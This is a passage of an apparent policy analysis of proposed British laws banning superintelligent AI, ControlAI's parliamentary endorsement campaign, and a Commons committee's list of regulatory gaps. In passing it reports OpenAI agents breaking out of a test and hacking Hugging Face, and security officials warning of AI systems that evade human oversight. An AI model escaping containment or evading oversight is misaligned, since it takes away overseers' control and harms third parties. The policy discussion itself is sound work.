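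If a London company trained a model that could break into almost any computer network but was mediocre at everything else, few researchers would call it superintelligent. A court applying the draft would first ask whether the model adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, as modern models do, and then whether it could defeat one of the named authorities. A model that could disable police emergency systems across the country probably could, and the damage to national security could easily be serious. The company would then have built an illegal superintelligence, even if the model acted only on human orders, because the definition does not require autonomy. A model that outperformed every mathematician and novelist but could not threaten the state would be legal.

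The draft would ban developing a superintelligent system, whether intentionally or recklessly, and deploying or operating one. It would also restrict three kinds of "precursor". The first is computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep records of their customers, and all suppliers would have to report suspected offences. The second is a set of four AI skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data. The third is automated AI research, which the draft would ban if the AI shapes the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage.

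| Conduct | Maximum penalty in ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Automating AI research without the required human approval | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions in training | A fine, at a level ministers would set |
| Obstructing an inspector or ignoring an order to stop work | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
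| Failing to keep or supply records of computing customers | A civil penalty |

Courts would also order the destruction of the models involved, unless investigators needed them as evidence. Ministers could suspend work for up to six months at a time if a dangerous skill neared a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no rule.

These restrictions would affect companies well before anyone built a superintelligence. Deliberately making a model much better at breaking into networks would count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if the developer meant to help cyber defenders. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. On that trend, almost any new frontier model developed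 in Britain would raise questions under the draft. In a November letter to Andy Burnham, quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute also warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

Supporters can reply that a ban is useless if it takes effect only once the system exists. If self-improving AI is the most likely way to lose control, the law has to stop the process earlier, which is a good reason to regulate automated research. Treating all deliberate progress in hacking ability as a step towards superintelligence is harder to justify, because the government uses the same ability to find weaknesses in its own software.

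The ban would not apply to work carried out wholly abroad. It could still cover Google DeepMind if a substantial part of the work on a model took place in London, even if the training happened in America. For everything else the draft relies on diplomacy, requiring ministers to seek a worldwide treaty banning superintelligence, enforced by inspections, and to hold a ministerial meeting on it at least every six months. It could not make the United States or China agree. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on a similar effort in Washington, but Out-Law considered the American bill unlikely to get far under Trump.

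Ministers would not back the bill but were still "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The second reading was due on 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). There is no known record of a debate or vote that day, and MPs probably never reached the bill, as often happens to Ten Minute Rule bills. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru was due to lead a debate on advanced AI six days later, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems.

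### The smaller parties

The Liberal Democrats promised a cross-sector framework for regulating AI in their 2024 manifesto, which puts the party's official policy closest to a general AI law. Clement-Jones went further in January 2026, when he called for binding legislation before superintelligence arrives. He also personally signed an international appeal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but this prohibition is not a manifesto commitment.

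Lake wants binding rules for the most powerful systems, limits on developing superintelligence and an international agreement. His debate was originally due on 26 October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). Lake said Plaid Cymru was "at the forefront of this vital conversation", so he clearly sees the cause as his party's. But he was leading a backbench debate, and a speech there does not commit Plaid as a manifesto or conference vote would.

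The Greens' 2024 manifesto asked for a precautionary approach to AI and closer alignment with European rules. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was the most sceptical speaker in Fairfax's debate. She said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and cited experts who believe that language models will never reach it without some kind of physical body. She was more concerned about society's dependence on fragile systems, and described a power cut in Berlin that had just left 45,000 households without electricity, some for days. This was her own view, though it is compatible with her party's caution. A model with no body and no general intelligence could still meet the definition in Sobel's bill if it could disable the systems the state depends on, so her argument weakens the case for the bill less than it might seem to.

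SNP politicians were among the signatories of a September letter supporting the bill, but they signed as individuals. The SNP does not take seats in the Lords, and no Reform UK peer spoke in the debates of 8 January or 4 June, so the debates are no guide to either party's policy.

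## What parliamentary endorsements have changed in policy

Few British parties have an official policy on superintelligence, but many of their members have signed ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* about it. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It concludes that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks if the government keeps "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

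### What a signature commits a member to

Signatories to ControlAI's statement accept that others have warned about extinction, but they do not have to agree with the warning. The only danger they assert themselves is that superintelligent AI would compromise security. The statement does not define superintelligence or predict when anyone might build it. Signatories ask Labour to fulfil its manifesto pledge, but the statement leaves the details open. The short bill that Labour shelved would arguably have met this request, although it seems that the bill would have done little more than make testing compulsory.

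ControlAI calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. Some signatories of the statement agree, including Lord Fairfax, who asked for a prohibition in the Lords in January 2026. Lord Watson also signed, but he has argued for duties on frontier developers. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour supporter of the statement said they had signed a separate open letter backing an international prohibition. Viscount Camrose also signed, but he did not ask for a British statute when he spoke for the Conservatives in January. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, he had called the month before for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models.

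The statement is worded loosely enough for all of them to sign, which probably helped ControlAI recruit across parties. For the same reason, the number of signatories does not measure how many members support a ban or think AI could cause extinction.

A letter to Andy Burnham on 11 September 2026 is a better guide to support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back Alex Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). ControlAI had counted 93 supporters of the statement at Westminster in May, so the letter, which asked for more, drew about three-quarters as many names within three days of the bill's introduction. The two groups only partly overlap. Baroness Benjamin,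 for example, signed the letter but was not on the May list. Some supporters of the statement may have refused to back a ban, and others may not have replied in time.

### How ControlAI gathered the names

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in November 2024, with about three staff working on Parliament. They approached politicians cold, offered each a briefing on extinction risk, and asked for a signature. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and act in Parliament. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters went on to sign. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's tools, but these produced only five to ten signatures. The figures come from an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

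By May 2026, ControlAI had published a list of 120 different supporters: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures (16 in Scotland, nine in Wales and seven in Northern Ireland). The MPs make up 6.8% of the 650 in the Commons. ControlAI's total was 125, so the public list probably left out five supporters at Westminster. Even if all five were MPs, the share would be only 7.5%. The devolved members can add to the pressure on ministers, but they have no vote at Westminster, where a frontier AI law would have to pass.

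ControlAI does not label its supporters by party. The table below matches the MPs to the parties they were elected for in 2024.

| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| SNP | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Greens | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservatives | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
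| SDLP | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Reform UK and all others | 0 | 26 | 0% |

Only one Liberal Democrat MP signed, although the party's manifesto promised to regulate AI. Conservative support came mostly from about 17 peers. Labour supplied more MPs than every other party combined, but far too few to defeat the government. Labour won a majority of 174 in 2024, so nearly 90 of its MPs would have to vote with a united opposition.

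Serving ministers rarely sign statements like this. Collective responsibility requires them to support government policy in public or resign, and this statement implies that the government has broken a promise. That keeps around a hundred Labour MPs off the list, whatever they privately think, and more if their parliamentary aides are included. It also means that almost no one on the list makes government policy.

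### Rising support and government decisions

Support grew fastest while ministers were retreating from the pledge.

| Period | Support in Parliament | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | ControlAI begins its briefings | Ministers hold back their AI bill |
| December 2025 | More than 100 supporters | The science department replies that AI is already regulated |
| May 2026 | About 125 supporters | The King's Speech contains no AI bill |
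| September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers sign the letter to Burnham | Ministers decline to back Sobel's bill |
| October to early December 2026 | No newer total known | An AI amendment to the cyber bill, four guardrails, and a refusal to make testing compulsory |

When the campaign passed 100 names, Booth (2025) reported in the Guardian that its supporters feared ministers were moving too slowly in the face of industry lobbying. The next King's Speech, five months later, did not include the law they wanted. Ministers were a little more open in September 2026. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible without committing Narayan to one.

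Government policy moved away from the campaign's aims while the campaign gathered its first 125 signatures. This weakens the case that signatures drive policy, but it does not prove that the endorsements had no effect, since ministers might have dropped the pledge sooner without them.

### The Effective Altruism Forum evaluation

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 supporters in 16 months was a lot. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, on causes including climate change, an EU referendum and Palestinian rights. For each one they recorded how many politicians it had recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. ControlAI recruited about 94 politicians a year, or 31 for each member of its parliamentary staff. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in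 about a year, but it had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. Zero Hour, a small climate group, averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI had no insiders or celebrities to help it at the start, and its subject was unfamiliar to most politicians.

The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of their data and had the chance to comment on their draft. Their comparison with Zero Hour probably also favours ControlAI's campaign, because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first and the evaluators compared ControlAI's first 16 months with Zero Hour's average over five and a half years.

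The estimate that ControlAI has reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians also looks too high. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together, so it seems to include supporters from the devolved legislatures without adding those legislatures' members to the total. The 93 supporters at Westminster would be about 6.6% of that total.

Recruiting politicians does not necessarily change the law. Zero Hour has the support of 246 parliamentarians, about twice as many as ControlAI, but its Climate and Nature Bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth did better with its Big Ask campaign, which persuaded 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began. The evaluators compare that with ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months, but a government bill is a much greater achievement than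 a list of supporters. Seventeen months after ControlAI began its outreach, the government announced a legislative programme with no frontier AI bill.

The evaluators accept that it "remains to be seen" whether support will lead to enacted policy, but they conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that ControlAI is unusually good at recruiting backbenchers and peers.

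lgonza and the co-author also found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with roughly one between ministers and ControlAI. They point out that the figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and ministers are supposed to meet companies. The gap may still help explain why so many signatures have had so little effect on ministers.

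### The case for influence, and the rival causes

ControlAI helped bring about two Lords debates in January 2026 and advised on Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill that March. According to the evaluators, the amendment was the first proposed British legislation to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI then drafted the bill that Sobel introduced in September. Ministers had to respond to these proposals in public, something they might otherwise have avoided.

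Ministers' language has changed too. In January 2026 a minister stressed that people disagreed about what superintelligence was. By October Kanishka Narayan was announcing that the age of superintelligence had begun, and in November Burnham warned of AI that could improve itself beyond human control. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in Parliament, had said that success would mean the government formally recognising superintelligent AI as a national and global threat, putting guardrails in place, and investing seriously in British AI. Burnham has gone some way towards recognising the threat and setting guardrails, although the guardrails are not yet binding.

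But Rishi Sunak was already talking about "super intelligence" in October 2023, a year before ControlAI's first briefing, so the campaign did not bring the idea to government. Other causes also fit the timing of the change better. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, is not on ControlAI's list, but she asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient in light of the break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Sobel used the same incident to argue for his bill in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

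Security officials had been warning about AI for longer. In January 2026, a Labour peer reminded the Lords that the head of MI5 had spoken of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight" (Westminster Brief). By June, another peer had named the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury and military chiefs among those pressing for action (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

On 9 September, two days before the date on the letter from MPs and peers, Burnham acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had already put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, had asked Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from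 the AI Security Institute.

Burnham's warning in November followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) treats as part of the background. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. According to Byrne's transcript, when he explained the sources of his new position, he named the institute, his conversations with the AI companies and his talks with other leaders, but not backbenchers or campaigners. This is the most direct evidence available on whether parliamentary endorsements influenced him, but it is not conclusive, as a prime minister may prefer to credit experts.

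Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing, because when ministers postponed the bill in June 2025, a large majority already wanted the government to be able to halt dangerous AI products.

The endorsements probably mattered most as preparation. When events pushed ministers into talking about loss of control, ControlAI had already made sure that an amendment, a draft bill and dozens of briefed politicians were ready. The endorsements' effect is hard to separate from that of events, because the letter reached ministers in September, after the summer's break-ins and before the cyberattack and the institute's warning in November.

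### California, New York and the EU

Other governments have passed binding laws on frontier developers without a campaign like this one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models.

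The evaluators note that the EU law does not directly address extinction. They also found only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign began, the American congressman Ted Lieu. No list comparable to ControlAI's is known from either American state. Binding AI laws can therefore pass without mass endorsement from legislators, and the endorsements ControlAI has gathered have not yet produced one in Britain.

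The endorsement campaign could still raise the chances of a binding law, and it may be more useful in Britain than in the United States. A state legislator can often get a bill to a vote without the governor's support, although the governor can veto it afterwards. A British backbencher usually needs ministers to provide the time, so the campaign has to persuade the government before Parliament can vote on a bill. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests that disclosure and reporting duties are easier to pass than stronger controls.

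### The business committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed case for legislation. Unlike signatories, who endorse a text somebody else wrote, the committee questioned witnesses and made its own recommendations. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Only one of the 11, Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list, so the campaign's recruiting is unlikely to explain the committee's conclusions.

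The Joint Committee on Human Rights has closer ties to the campaign. Sobel chairs it, and four of the 12 members named in its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) signed the statement. But the AI bill the committee called for in September was mainly meant to deal with discrimination, privacy and redress.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited whistleblowers, the resignations of safety experts and warnings from senior security figures as its reasons for opening an inquiry into AI security risks (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On the first day, it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

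The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will get early access to models, or that any action will follow when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identified ten gaps and made recommendations on each. The government normally replies to such reports within two months. No formal reply is known yet, but ministers have since commented on several of the issues.

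| Gap identified by the committee | Ministers' position by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | The institute will publish proposed international standards |
| No statutory access to models | Jonathan Reynolds opposes compulsory testing before release |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Burnham wants independent experts to check, under an international agreement |
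| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Burnham wants people to be able to step in, but has proposed no legal duty |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | No duty proposed |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Burnham wants rapid reporting, and the cyber bill may cover some incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No such power announced |
| Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Burnham wants models kept away from bad actors |
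| Inadequate liability and redress | No specific response known |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No specific response known |

The committee's programme would satisfy the ControlAI statement and go well beyond it, because the committee specifies the powers and duties it wants and the signatories ask only for binding regulation. It also recommends a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and an international convention on AI safety. Its ten gaps do not include the lack of a ban on superintelligence, so supporters of Sobel's bill might find the programme too weak. However, a power to halt deployment would let ministers stop a particular system without first deciding whether it was superintelligent.

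On 30 November, Byrne told Burnham that Burnham's four principles echoed the committee's report. Both call for incident reporting and independent checks by experts, who Burnham suggested might work inside the AI companies. But the committee wants Parliament to make these duties law, while Burnham is seeking international agreement on them first. On 6 December, Reynolds rejected compulsory testing, which the committee's proposed powers of access would have made possible.
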